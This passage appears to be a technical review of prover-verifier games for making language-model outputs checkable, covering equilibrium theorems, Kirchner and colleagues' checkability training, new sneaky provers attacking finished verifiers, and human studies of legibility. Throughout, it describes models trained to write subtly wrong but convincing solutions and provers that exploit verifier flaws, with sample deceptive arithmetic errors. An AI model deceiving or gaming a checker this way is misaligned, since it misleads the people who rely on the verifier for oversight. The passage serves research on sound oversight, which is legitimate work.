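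This problem goes away if the prover must play an exact best response and the verifier's tolerance is 1 − m. A verifier then counts as nearly optimal exactly when its errors add up to less than 1, and the verifiers that meet this condition are exactly those that belong to some valid system.

In both versions, "approximate" is broad enough to include a verifier that accepts true claims with probability 0.55 and false ones with probability 0.5. Reducing both error rates to 1% by repetition would take about 2,200 runs with fresh random choices.

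### When average-loss training is enough

Hammond and Adam-Day name two obstacles to reaching such an equilibrium by training. One is that machine learning normally minimises the average loss on a sample, but the theorem is about the worst loss on any input.

Their Proposition 9 gives two conditions under which ordinary training is good enough:

1. With enough examples, the worst loss in the sample is close to the worst loss on all inputs, for every pair of strategies.
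2. On the sample, the strategies with the lowest average loss have a worst-case loss at most ρ above the lowest achievable.

If both hold, then with high probability the worst-case loss after ordinary training is at most slightly more than ρ above the best possible.

The first condition holds, for example, if the loss changes only gradually between similar inputs. One can then cover the input space with K small regions and sample until each region contains an example. If every region has probability at least p, a sample of ln(K/δ)/ln(1/(1 − p)) examples will reach all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 regions with a probability of 0.001 each and 95% confidence, that is about 9,900 examples.

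Computer programs don't fit this description well. Changing one character can turn a correct program into a wrong one, and a verifier that misses the change has a loss of 0 on the correct program and 1 on the wrong one.

The second condition is also hard to meet when bad failures can be rare. Let φ be the smallest share of inputs on which the loss can come within τ of its worst value W. Hammond and Adam-Day show that ρ can be taken as (1 − φ)W + φτ, for whichever τ makes this smallest. Suppose W = 1 and τ = 0.1. If at least 90% of inputs always have a loss within 0.1 of the worst, ρ is 0.19, and a low average loss guarantees a fairly low worst-case loss. If the share may be as small as 1%, ρ is 0.991, and a low average guarantees almost nothing about the worst case. Ordinary training is therefore safe when a verifier can't fail badly on any input without failing on almost all of them, a condition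 that doesn't hold if the verifier has a rare flaw that a prover can search for.

The alternative is to add a third player, an adversary that looks for bad inputs. It chooses one "yes" input and one "no" input, and its reward is the verifier's total probability of error on the two. The verifier commits first, then the prover, and the adversary moves last. By Proposition 10, the approximate equilibria of this game give the same verifiers and provers as those of the worst-case game, because an adversary that plays its best response always picks the two worst inputs. In the game with rare inputs, it would always choose the two rare ones against the verifier that favours U1.

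The adversary must be able to produce any input, and Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that this may not be possible. It must also know the correct labels, because it chooses one input with each label. This is easy for claims about divisors, since anyone can multiply two numbers to make a true claim and run a primality test to confirm that a claim is false. For programs written to an informal specification, the adversary would have to decide whether its own program is correct, which is the problem the verifier was supposed to solve.

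### Following the gradient through the prover's response

The other obstacle is finding a verifier-led equilibrium at all. Ordinary gradient descent updates the verifier's parameters as if the prover's were fixed, but the verifier, as leader, must also account for how the prover will react.

Let v and p stand for the parameters of the verifier and the prover, L_V and L_P for their losses, and p*(v) for the prover's best response. The slope that the leader should follow is

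dL_V/dv = ∂L_V/∂v + (∂L_V/∂p) × (dp*/dv)

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second measures how much the verifier gains or loses because the prover adapts. To find dp*/dv, one uses the fact that the prover's own slope ∂L_P/∂p is zero at its best response and must stay zero as v changes. This gives

dp*/dv = −(∂²L_P/∂p²)⁻¹ × ∂²L_P/∂p∂v

The inverse in this formula is that of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the prover's loss. It converts a change in the prover's slope into the distance the prover will move. (The update rule printed in the paper omits the brackets that would apply the verifier's learning rate to both terms of the slope.)

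An example in which each player has one parameter shows what the extra term does. Let the prover's loss be (p − v)², so that its best response is to copy v, and let the verifier's loss be (v − 1)² + p². With p fixed, the verifier's best choice is v = 1. The prover copies it, giving a Nash equilibrium at v = p = 1, where the verifier's loss is 1. If the verifier leads, p will equal v, so it minimises (v − 1)² + v² instead. It chooses v = 1/2, which halves its loss to 1/2. At v = p = 1 the verifier's ordinary gradient is zero, but the full slope, which includes the prover's response, is 2, so the verifier can reduce its loss by lowering v.

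A prover with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and Hammond and Adam-Day describe the necessary calculation as intractable for large provers. One shortcut is to replace the inverse Hessian with the prover's learning rate. This is the idea behind LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a 2018 method in which each player anticipates a single learning step by the other. In the example, with a learning rate of 0.1, the verifier expects the prover to move by a fifth of the change in v instead of all of it. The verifier settles at v = 0.83 with a loss of 0.72, between the Nash equilibrium and the leader's best result. LOLA may also fail to converge, although a blend of LOLA and a related method does converge locally.

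The prover should also learn faster than the verifier. The formula for the leader's slope is correct only when the prover is at its best response, so the verifier can be misled if the prover lags behind. Hammond and Adam-Day cite a 2020 result by Tanner Fiez, Benjamin Chasnov and Lillian Ratliff that applies when the verifier's learning rate becomes vanishingly small relative to the prover's. In that case, training that starts close enough to a local verifier-led equilibrium converges to the neighbourhood of that equilibrium with high probability.

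The 2021 experiment on the erasure channel did the reverse, with five verifier updates for each prover update. The faster player keeps adapting to the other, so on speed alone the verifier was the follower. This did no harm because the slower player leads only if it also anticipates the other's reaction, and the prover in that experiment followed its ordinary gradient, which ignores that reaction. For the same reason, a fast prover alone doesn't make the verifier a leader. In the one-parameter example, training with a fast prover and ordinary gradients would still end at the Nash equilibrium.

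### Graphs and code

Hammond and Adam-Day tested their game on two tasks. In the first, the verifier decides whether two graphs are isomorphic, meaning that relabelling the nodes of one can make it identical to the other. The dataset had 10,000 pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 nodes each. Half of the pairs were isomorphic, and a fifth were kept for testing. Both players were small graph neural networks, and the prover had five graph-processing layers while the verifier had two. Fewer layers make it harder to tell similar graphs apart, so the verifier couldn't solve every case alone. They trained each version of the game for 5,000 steps with ten random seeds.

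In the many-round game with one prover, the verifier became almost perfect. Verifiers did not improve in the one-message game, in debate (where two provers argue for opposite verdicts) or in a version with two cooperating provers. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute the difference mainly to the task, which has an easy strategy: the verifier picks a random node in one graph and asks the prover for the matching node in the other. A prover can answer reliably if the graphs are isomorphic and will often have no good answer if they aren't. This strategy is impossible in the one-message game, where the verifier can't ask anything, and harder to learn with two provers.

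The experiments also varied the size of the verifier and compared a trained prover with one that sent random messages. The largest verifiers could do the task without help. The trained prover made the most difference to verifiers that couldn't solve the task alone but could learn to question the prover.

The second task was to judge whether a Python program meets a specification written in English. Hammond and Adam-Day took 4,877 programming problems from a public collection, each with two human solutions. They had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one solution to each problem, then checked that the altered program was still valid Python and failed at least one test. The median change was seven characters. The provers were copies of GPT-4o and the verifiers copies of GPT-4o-mini, both OpenAI models from 2024 that are far behind those available in late 2026. The prover always argued that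 the program was correct, in messages of at most 150 words, and the verifier could question it before deciding.

Training took eight rounds of expert iteration, in which a model learns by imitating its own successful attempts. After each round, both players were retrained from their original state on all exchanges so far that had earned them a reward. Every version of the game gave higher accuracy on the test problems than a verifier trained alone. The many-round games with one and with two provers raised it the most, by about 11%.

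Part of this gain may come from how the lone verifier was trained. Expert iteration keeps only the exchanges in which the verifier was right. The lone verifier initially rejected most programs, so most of its successes were rejections, and training on them made it reject even more. Hammond and Adam-Day then tried replacing the verifier's verdict with the true label in 80% of the exchanges at first, falling to none by the end. This made the lone verifier much more accurate, while the versions with provers changed only slightly, some for the better and some for the worse. There is other evidence that the prover helps, since even before any training, GPT-4o-mini was more accurate when it could question GPT-4o, at all three levels of difficulty in the collection.

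To estimate worst-case performance, the researchers ran the trained players ten times on each test program and measured the share of programs on which the verifier was wrong all ten times. The paper plots these shares but does not give the numbers. Most versions of the game had a much lower share than the lone verifier, and the version with two cooperating provers had the lowest. The variant with true labels reduced the share further in every version.

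A verifier can do better on this measure by varying its verdicts as well as by being more accurate. If it is right on 70% of programs and always gives the same verdict on the same program, it fails every time on the other 30%. If it instead has a 70% chance of being right on each program, independently in each run, it is wrong ten times in a row on about six programs in a million. After training, the lone verifier was either nearly always right or nearly always wrong on a given program. With a prover, the verifier's verdicts usually still varied from run to run. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this variation rather than from fewer mistakes.

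The measure also provides little evidence about soundness as the theorem defines it, because it covers about 490 test problems and only the provers that emerged from training. Unlike the 2021 experiments, this one did not test frozen verifiers against new attacks.

Neither experiment used an adversary to choose the inputs or updated the verifier in anticipation of the prover's response, although the theory calls for both. The graph networks each learned by a standard reinforcement-learning method that treats the other player as part of the environment, and the language models learned by imitation. In their April 2025 conference slides, Hammond and Adam-Day wrote that these equilibria were challenging to reach and that training algorithms still needed much progress.

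## How language-model training departs from the game

Kirchner and colleagues turned the game for written solutions into a procedure for language models called checkability training. It keeps the theorem's order of play, because the verifier's weights stay fixed while the prover trains against them. But the verifier doesn't anticipate the prover's response, the prover can't choose freely among all solutions, and training stops before either player has found its best strategy.

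### One round of training

Both players start from models in OpenAI's GPT-4 family, lightly trained on mathematical text. In the main experiment, the verifier has a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The researchers split their school mathematics problems at random into two halves, one for each player, so the two never train on the same problem. Each round then has four steps:

1. Collect solutions to the verifier's problems from the starting model and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each.
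2. Train a new verifier, from its starting weights, to score the correct solutions above the incorrect ones.
3. Fix the verifier and train a new prover, also from its starting weights, by reinforcement learning on the prover's problems. A coin toss decides the role for each problem. In the sneaky role, the prompt also asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
4. Stop the prover, add it to the collection and begin the next round.

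In the first round, the only incorrect solutions are the starting model's natural mistakes. The number of solutions per problem and the amount of verifier training stay constant across rounds. No weights carry over between rounds, so earlier exploits affect later training only through the mixture of solutions.

| Part of the game | Theorem | Checkability training |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's choice | Lowest loss against the prover's best response | Low loss on solutions from earlier provers |
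| Verifier's scores | Between 0 and 1, compared with the truth | Any number, compared between solutions to the same problem |
| Prover's roles | Independent of each other | Share one set of weights |
| Prover's options | Every mapping from problems to solutions | Whatever training can reach from the starting model |
| Prover's response | Exact best response | Training stops early or after a fixed number of steps |
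| Prover's reward | Meets the alignment and score conditions | The main reward breaks both for low-scoring solutions |

### A verifier that learns from past provers

In checkability training, the verifier fits solutions that already exist, and its remaining flaws show up only when the next prover finds them.

Suppose the starting model answers the pens problem only with A ("four packs, and four times two is 8") and C ("twelve times two is 24"). The first verifier learns to accept A and reject C, but its data don't determine how it scores D ("three packs, and three times two is 6"). If it accepts D, the sneaky prover will learn to send D. The second verifier trains on C and D and learns to reject both. The procedure therefore needs another round to reject D, which a verifier leading the game would have ruled out from the start. With a million incorrect solutions, it could need a million rounds,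 unless the verifier generalizes from those it has seen.

Keeping the earlier solutions in the mixture prevents a cycle. If a second verifier were trained only on the latest prover's solutions, its data would include A and D but not C. It might then accept C again, and the next sneaky prover would go back to producing it.

The mixture also dilutes new exploits. If the starting model has the same share as each later prover, the latest prover supplies only 20% of the fifth verifier's data. Kim and Lee give each round twice the weight of the one before, so the latest of five sources supplies 16/31 of the data, or about 52%.

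Related evidence on reusing old data comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores a language model's answers. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained both models over four rounds, using a larger model to simulate the human judges. Training each new reward model on all the data so far worked much better than using only the latest data or a sample of fixed size. Checkability training is closer to the fixed-size sample, because new solutions replace some of the old ones. Restarting the language model from its original weights each round, as checkability training does with the prover, was robust but limited how far the model could improve. Under every design, the language model still exploited the reward model to some extent after four rounds. These experiments had no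 sneaky role and used much smaller models, so they are only indirect evidence about provers and verifiers.

The lack of anticipation would do no harm if training reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the game for written solutions, every Nash equilibrium is complete and sound, provided that the verifier can choose a perfect classifier. But Kirchner and colleagues aim only for an approximate local equilibrium. In a local equilibrium, as Hammond and Adam-Day define it, neither player can gain by switching to another strategy within a limited region of settings. A prover outside that region could still fool the verifier.

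### Scores that rank solutions

The theorem compares each score with the solution's true correctness. Checkability training instead compares a correct solution z₊ with an incorrect solution z₋ to the same problem. The verifier gives each a score V, which can be any number, and its loss on the pair is

−log σ(V(x, z₊) − V(x, z₋)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

(The formula printed in the paper omits the minus sign.) The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Suppose a verifier gives the correct and incorrect solutions scores of 5 and 3 on one problem, and 1 and −1 on another. Both gaps are 2, so the loss on each pair is only 0.13. But no single threshold accepts both correct solutions and rejects both incorrect ones, since any threshold that rejects the 3 also rejects the correct solution that scored 1. A verifier can therefore rank every pair correctly even if no threshold makes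 it both complete and sound.

Kirchner and colleagues add a small penalty on the square of each score to prevent this. If a problem's two scores are m + 1 and m − 1, their average square is m² + 1, which is smallest when m is zero. A sufficiently flexible verifier that minimised the whole loss would therefore give each problem the scores 1 and −1, and a threshold of zero would work for both problems.

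This training requires more of the verifier than the theorem does in one respect. An equilibrium verifier may reject any correct solution that the helpful prover doesn't use, such as B ("twelve minus four is 8"). In training, however, if an earlier prover wrote B, the verifier is penalized for ranking it below an incorrect solution.

The choice of loss seems to matter little in practice. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found that the comparison loss led to much the same training dynamics as cross-entropy, which scores each solution separately. They chose the comparison loss for engineering convenience.

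### Two roles in one model

In checkability training, the helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different prompts, so training one role also changes the other.

Suppose an update to the shared model would exploit a flaw in the verifier, raising the average reward in the sneaky role by 0.3 but lowering it in the helpful role by 0.4. Averaged over the two roles, the reward would fall by 0.05, so training would not favor the update. It would favor the update for a separate sneaky prover. The verifier can therefore keep a flaw that the prover could exploit.

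Kirchner and colleagues suggest that shared weights may also explain why the helpful prover's accuracy fell near the end of each round. Kim and Lee saw a similar fall when they repeated the procedure with open models, using Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) as the prover and Qwen2 (1.5 billion) as the verifier. Neither study compared shared with separate weights over the full procedure, so the cause remains uncertain.

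The theorem also assumes that the sneaky prover has knowledge a model may lack. To avoid the correct answer reliably, a model has to know it, at least implicitly. Kim and Lee found training too slow until they gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. They also rescaled the verifier's scores to speed up training.

### Stopping short of the best response

Two features keep the prover close to its starting point. The first is a penalty for solutions that have become more likely than they were under the starting model. Wolf and colleagues write the usual form of the reward as

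R(x, z) − β log(π(z | x) / π₀(z | x))

where R is the reward before the penalty, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and starting models write solution z, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, the best policy gives each solution a probability proportional to π₀ × exp(R/β).

Suppose the starting model writes a certain deceptive solution once in a million attempts, and that solution earns 1 point more than every other. The best policy writes it about 2% of the time with β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time with β = 0.05. Halving β can therefore determine whether the prover reveals a flaw often enough for the next verifier to learn from it.

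The penalties in these experiments were probably too weak to hide a flaw in this way. Kirchner and colleagues describe theirs as small, and Kim and Lee used β = 0.001. The second feature, limited search, matters more. Reinforcement learning can reward only the solutions the prover writes, so a rare exploit may never appear unless training first makes similar solutions more common.

The stopping rule shortens the search further. In the main experiment, a round ends when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. By then the prover has found an exploit that works well enough, but there may be better ones. In other experiments, the researchers trained for a fixed 4,000 or 8,000 steps instead and saw no qualitative difference from using the stopping rule.

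Training as a whole ends when the sneaky prover can no longer convince the verifier, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the study for general readers. The prover's failure could mean that the verifier is sound or that the prover didn't search for long enough. Kim and Lee stopped in round 4 because the sneaky prover had failed to match the helpful prover's scores in eight passes through the data.

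A rule based on averages can also miss a serious flaw. Suppose the helpful prover's correct solutions all score 2, while the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score 2 on 10% of problems and −2 on the rest. The sneaky prover's average is −1.6, far below 2, so it appears to have failed, even though the verifier scores its incorrect solutions as high as correct ones on one problem in ten.

### Three rewards for the prover

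Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards. For the first, the prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem while playing one role, and V′ is each solution's score minus the batch average.

- Signed relative convincingness (the signed reward): if V′ is above zero, the reward is V′ for a role-aligned solution and −V′ for a misaligned one. If V′ is zero or below, the reward is −1 in either case.
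- Correctness-gated convincingness (the gated reward): the reward is V for a role-aligned solution and −2 for a misaligned one.
- Verifier score alone: the reward is V, and the prover has no roles.

The table applies these to one batch of four solutions to the pens problem, whose scores average 0.3. For comparison, the prover is assumed to write the same batch in both roles.

| Solution | Correct | V | V′ | Signed, helpful | Signed, sneaky | Gated, helpful | Gated, sneaky | Score alone |
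|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 | 1.4 | −2 | 1.4 |
| B | Yes | 0.2 | −0.1 | −1 | −1 | 0.2 | −2 | 0.2 |
| C | No | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | No | −1.0 | −1.3 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The gated reward meets the theorem's alignment and score conditions as long as every score is above −2.

The signed reward meets both conditions only among solutions with above-average scores. In the helpful role, the incorrect solution C receives −0.3 and the correct solution B receives −1, which violates the alignment condition. The score condition also fails, because all below-average solutions receive −1, however low their scores. The reward is also unsuited to the theorem's deterministic provers, which would write the same solution throughout the batch, so V′ would always be zero and the reward always −1.

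The verifier's score alone meets the score condition but not the alignment condition. The resulting equilibrium can be unsound, because a prover that sends only A never tests how the verifier scores C.

### The reward that fits the theorem trained worse

The signed reward gave better results than the gated reward, even though only the gated reward meets the theorem's conditions. With the signed reward, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find convincing incorrect solutions as the rounds progressed. With the gated reward, the number of steps fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose only from round 5. Both experiments used a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute.

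The example batch suggests one reason. Switching from A to D, an incorrect solution that convinces nobody, raises a sneaky prover's gated reward from −2 to −1 but its signed reward only from −1.1 to −1. Under the signed reward, the prover gains much more by switching to a solution like C, which is both incorrect and convincing. The researchers designed the signed reward to put convincingness first. As one would expect, they found that the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly under the gated reward while its scores rose more slowly.

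The signed reward has a weakness of its own when the verifier is good. Suppose every correct solution scores 2 and every incorrect one −2. If 90% of the solutions in a large sneaky-role batch are correct, the average score is 1.6. A correct solution then earns −0.4 and an incorrect one −1, so the sneaky prover does better by being correct. Incorrect solutions earn more only when fewer than 75% of the batch is correct. At 50%, for example, a correct solution earns −2 and an incorrect one still earns −1.

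In later rounds, the sneaky prover took more steps to fall below 10% accuracy. This could mean the verifier had become harder to fool, but the reward may also have encouraged the prover to stay correct for longer, so the number of steps alone is weak evidence of soundness. The researchers also attacked the finished verifiers with separately trained sneaky provers.

The pattern under the signed reward was similar for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable. One prover answered a question about a father's age with many phrases about introducing useful notation, then gave the answer in dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust over the rounds. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes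 of a verifier similar to itself, but they say poorly chosen training settings could also explain the failures at both extremes.

Training on the verifier's score alone followed a different schedule. Each round continued until the prover exploited the verifier so thoroughly that its accuracy fell below 20%. The researchers then added correct and incorrect solutions from throughout the round to the next verifier's training data. The prover generally took longer to reach that point in later rounds, although this progress partly reversed for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute. This reward can therefore help expose flaws during training, even though it gives no guarantee at equilibrium. A prover that starts out correct may drift towards incorrect solutions as training raises its score, and the next verifier can learn from those solutions.

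### When the verifier learns style

Kirchner and colleagues offer a different explanation for the gated reward's poor results. After the first round, most correct solutions in the verifier's data come from helpful provers and most incorrect ones from sneaky provers. If the two roles write in different styles, the verifier can rely on style, a "tell" of the kind Anil and colleagues warned about, instead of checking the mathematics.

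Suppose 95% of helpful solutions are correct, 95% of sneaky ones are incorrect, and the two styles are easy to tell apart. A verifier that accepts every solution in the helpful style and rejects every one in the sneaky style is right 95% of the time without checking any calculations.

To measure how different the two roles had become, the researchers trained very small models, called discriminators, to guess which role had written a solution. They trained a separate one for every 400 steps of prover training. They scored each discriminator by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that it rates a randomly chosen helpful solution as more likely to be helpful than a randomly chosen sneaky one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

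| Reward | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | Close to 1 by the end | Close to 0.5 throughout |
| Gated | High | High |

With the signed reward, the roles' solutions were easy to tell apart in early rounds but hard to tell apart later. With the gated reward, they stayed easy to tell apart throughout training. Even a very small model could distinguish them, so the differences were probably superficial. The next verifier learns little about correctness from solutions that differ in this way. The researchers suggest that designers of such games check whether their rewards encourage the roles to separate early.

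These results show that the verifier could have used a stylistic shortcut, but not that it did. A direct test would give the verifier incorrect solutions in the helpful style and correct ones in the sneaky style, and check whether its scores depended on style or correctness. The researchers don't report such a test.

The AUC of 0.5 in the last round also has two possible explanations. The sneaky prover may have learned to write incorrect solutions in the helpful style, or it may have kept writing correct solutions for much of the round, as the signed reward can encourage. The discriminators' data contained equal numbers of solutions from each role, but the researchers don't mention balancing them for correctness. Comparing only incorrect solutions from the two roles would help distinguish the two explanations.

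Tuning may also account for some of the difference between the rewards. The researchers tuned the shares of earlier rounds in the mixture using the signed reward at one verifier size, based on whether robustness increased from round to round. They then used the same shares for the gated reward. This gave the signed reward an advantage on robustness, the measure by which it did better. The researchers acknowledge that the gated reward might have needed different settings or more rounds.

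An intermediate reward would make a useful comparison. In Kim and Lee's version for rewritten solutions, a sneaky solution earns −2 if it is correct or if its score is no better than average, and otherwise earns its rescaled score. In the example batch, only C would earn a positive reward, and A, B and D would each earn −2. The reward would therefore encourage neither unconvincing errors nor correct solutions. The sneaky model needed more steps to find convincing errors in the second round than in the first, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because Kim and Lee also gave the model the right answer and another model's solution to work from. They leave a comparison of rewards to future work.

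Changing how the incorrect solutions are made could also reduce differences in style. In *SPC* (2025), a sneaky generator takes a correct solution and rewrites a single step. The altered step counts as an error only if a language model succeeds at least 75% of the time when continuing from the original step and never when continuing from the altered one. The correct and incorrect versions are identical up to that step, so a model trained to judge the step can't rely on the style of the earlier text. The altered steps may still have a recognisable style.

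## Measured soundness and human legibility after training

In July 2024, Kirchner and colleagues reported how checkability training affected GPT-4-family models on school mathematics problems. The verifiers became harder to fool over successive rounds. People given 45 seconds per solution judged the final helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's, and better than those of a prover trained only for correct answers. Later experiments by other groups have mostly trained models against a fixed verifier, which the models often learned to exploit.

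### New sneaky provers against finished verifiers

During training, the sneaky prover shared its weights with the helpful prover, and this may have limited the sneaky prover's attacks. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained new provers that played only the sneaky role. These new provers attacked verifiers of several sizes from five rounds, starting with round 0, when the only mistakes in the verifier's training data were the starting model's natural ones.

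The attacks used the three rewards from training. With the signed and gated rewards, an attack succeeded when 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. With the verifier's score as the only reward, it succeeded when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

Attacks generally took more training steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack on a verifier from after round 0 succeeded within 8,000 training steps. When it had a thousandth, the signed and score-only attacks kept succeeding until round 4.

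These step counts measure how much training an attack takes. Kirchner and colleagues also interpret them as a rise in the compute needed to train a prover that fools the verifier. For the larger verifiers, the experiment gives only a lower limit on that compute, because the attacks stopped at 8,000 steps.

### What a failed attack leaves open

A failed attack shows only that one prover, with one reward and one starting point, didn't find an exploit in the time it had, which isn't enough to establish soundness. Suppose the prover writes 100 solutions at each step, or 800,000 in 8,000 steps. If the starting model writes a certain convincing error once in ten million solutions, the prover has about an 8% chance of producing it during the attack, unless training makes similar solutions more common.

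Measured robustness also depends on the attack. Kirchner and colleagues took verifiers trained against score-only provers and attacked them using the signed and gated rewards. Over the rounds, the verifiers generally became harder to exploit by the method used in their training, but their robustness to these other attacks rose only in some cases.

Kirchner and colleagues call their tests far from complete. They used only black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees the verifier's scores but not its weights, and they looked for errors fairly close to what an honest prover would write. They know of no simple way to test a verifier against every prover in a model family.

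Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, set a stricter standard for a model that acts as a checker, requiring a known limit on its chance of passing a false claim, whatever the prover does. In one of their examples, an organiser checks a conference schedule against one of its J requirements, picked at random. If the schedule breaks any requirement, this check will find the fault with probability at least 1/J. The limit comes from the structure of the task, and failed attacks on a neural network cannot establish such a limit, however many there are.

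### Choosing the best of many solutions

A second test, called balanced best-of-n, needs no new prover. The researchers sampled up to 2,560 solutions to each test problem from a round's helpful prover. They then had that round's verifier score n of them, half correct and half incorrect, and recorded how often the highest-scoring solution was correct. A verifier that guesses would get 50%. The equal split prevents a more accurate prover from raising its verifier's result.

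Larger values of n test the verifier more severely, because a single overrated error is enough to make it fail. Suppose 1% of incorrect solutions score above every correct one, and the verifier ranks all the others properly:

| n | Incorrect solutions in the set | Chance of choosing a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 99% |
| 20 | 10 | 90% |
| 200 | 100 | 37% |

Kirchner and colleagues found that performance on this test improved in later rounds. Each round pairs a new verifier with a new prover, so the improvement could mean that the verifier became better at judging or that the prover's mistakes became easier to spot, either of which would help a user. The set of problems also changes between rounds, because a problem counts only if the prover has given at least n/2 correct and n/2 incorrect solutions to it. At n = 200, this rules out any problem that the prover gets wrong less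 than about 4% of the time.

The incorrect solutions in this test are the helpful prover's own mistakes rather than attempts to deceive the verifier, so the test provides less evidence about soundness than the attacks do.

### Verifiers that are too small or too large

Checkability training failed with both the smallest verifier, which had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and the largest, which had as much compute as the prover. In both cases the provers' solutions were hard to follow. The provers trained with the largest verifier were accurate, unlike those trained with the smallest.

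Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the smallest verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all, and that the largest is similar enough to the sneaky prover that the prover can predict its mistakes. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns more generally that a language model verifying arguments near the limit of its competence may reject good ones as well as miss flaws in bad ones.

Poor tuning may be another cause, because the researchers had chosen the mixture of old and new solutions for a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute.

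The score-only experiments give some reason to think that tuning isn't the whole explanation. The researchers also tuned the mixture in these experiments for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute. But the verifiers that gained most had between three thousandths and a hundredth of the prover's compute, and the mixture hadn't been tuned for those sizes. Verifiers with a thousandth or less, and the one as large as the prover, gained less.

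If the sneaky prover benefits from its similarity to the verifier, an equally capable verifier from another model family should do better than a copy of the prover. Kirchner and colleagues don't report such a test. Kim and Lee used different families in their replication, and their sneaky prover failed to catch up in round 4. Their verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, but parameter counts can't be compared directly with pretraining compute. Their models were also much smaller, and they changed several other parts of the procedure. In a preliminary run with a verifier a third the size of their main one, they saw little improvement in legibility.

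### Human judges with 45 seconds per solution

The main human study compared solutions from the helpful prover at the end of each round, the starting model, and a baseline prover after 3,000 and 7,000 steps of training only for correctness. Seventy-five contractors judged whether solutions were correct, with a strict limit of 45 seconds per solution and no calculators or scratch paper. Each contractor saw randomly assigned solutions, with a balance of correct and incorrect ones from each source. Contractors worked for at most four hours, and their pay did not depend on their accuracy. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

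The contractors became noticeably slower and less accurate at checking the correctness-only prover's solutions as its training went on. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The decline was greatest on problems that the prover couldn't solve reliably, which is where a human check would be most useful.

Human judges' accuracy and speed on the helpful prover's solutions improved over the rounds, and by the end both matched those for the starting model's solutions. Checkability training raised the prover's own accuracy and kept, or recovered, the original model's legibility, but didn't improve on it.

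The correctness-only prover's solutions became longer, because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible. A 45-second limit penalises both length and obscurity, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of human checking shows that length alone can cause many correct solutions to be rejected. If a person checks each step correctly 97% of the time and rejects a solution at the first apparent fault, a correct solution of ten steps has about a 74% chance of being accepted, and one of twenty steps about 54%.

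The choice of problems may also have made the stronger provers' solutions harder to judge. The researchers left out problems for which a prover gave only correct or only incorrect solutions, about a third of the total in each round. A very accurate prover gets only hard problems wrong, so the remaining problems are harder on average. This could explain some of the decline with the correctness-only prover. The helpful prover's results improved even though the same effect would have tended to lower them.

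The instructions asked contractors to judge the whole solution, not just its final answer. But the researchers may have scored the verdicts by the final answer, which is how they define correctness elsewhere. If so, they would have counted a contractor's careful rejection of "Twelve minus four is 8" for the pens problem as an error.

### The pilot with sneaky solutions

Only an earlier and smaller study tested whether sneaky solutions also fool people. Kirchner and colleagues call this pilot potentially flawed.

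| | Main study | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 75, four of them excluded | 10 |
| Time per solution | 45 seconds | 1 minute |
| Presentation | Solutions assigned at random | Earlier rounds first, over about a month |
| Main comparison | Helpful prover, starting model and correctness-only prover | Sneaky prover and score-only prover |

In the pilot, contractors labelled a fairly high share of the sneaky prover's solutions correctly, but the share fell over the rounds. The researchers suspect that learning or fatigue affected the data. Fatigue would lower accuracy in later rounds even if the solutions were no more deceptive, while learning would hide part of a real decline. Everyone saw the rounds in the same order, so these effects are confounded with changes in the solutions.

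The pilot found no significant change in human accuracy over three rounds of score-only training. That result has the same weakness, and so does a comparison involving the verifier as large as its prover.

GPT-4's ratings of short portions of the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions provide independent evidence that the errors became subtler. The lowest rating in each solution stayed very low, so GPT-4 could still find a flaw, but the average rating rose. Early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, whereas later ones were mostly sound, with one local error.

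In an example from OpenAI, Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from round 1 correctly calculates Shawna's age as 9 but then gives five times nine as 36. One from round 3 multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, and every calculation after that is right. A reader who checks only the arithmetic will catch the round 1 error but miss the one from round 3.

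### Why the theorem doesn't predict transfer to people

The equilibrium theorem concerns one verifier and the provers that respond to it. Neither player's loss involves people. If a person accepts a different set of solutions than the verifier does, the theorem does not bound that person's mistakes.

In one equilibrium of the pens problem, the verifier accepts only B, the nonsensical solution with the right answer. The helpful prover sends B, and suppose the sneaky prover sends C ("twelve times two is 24"). The verifier's loss is zero. A person who insists on valid reasoning rejects both solutions and is right about the final answer half the time. A hurried person who rejects B but finds C plausible is wrong both times.

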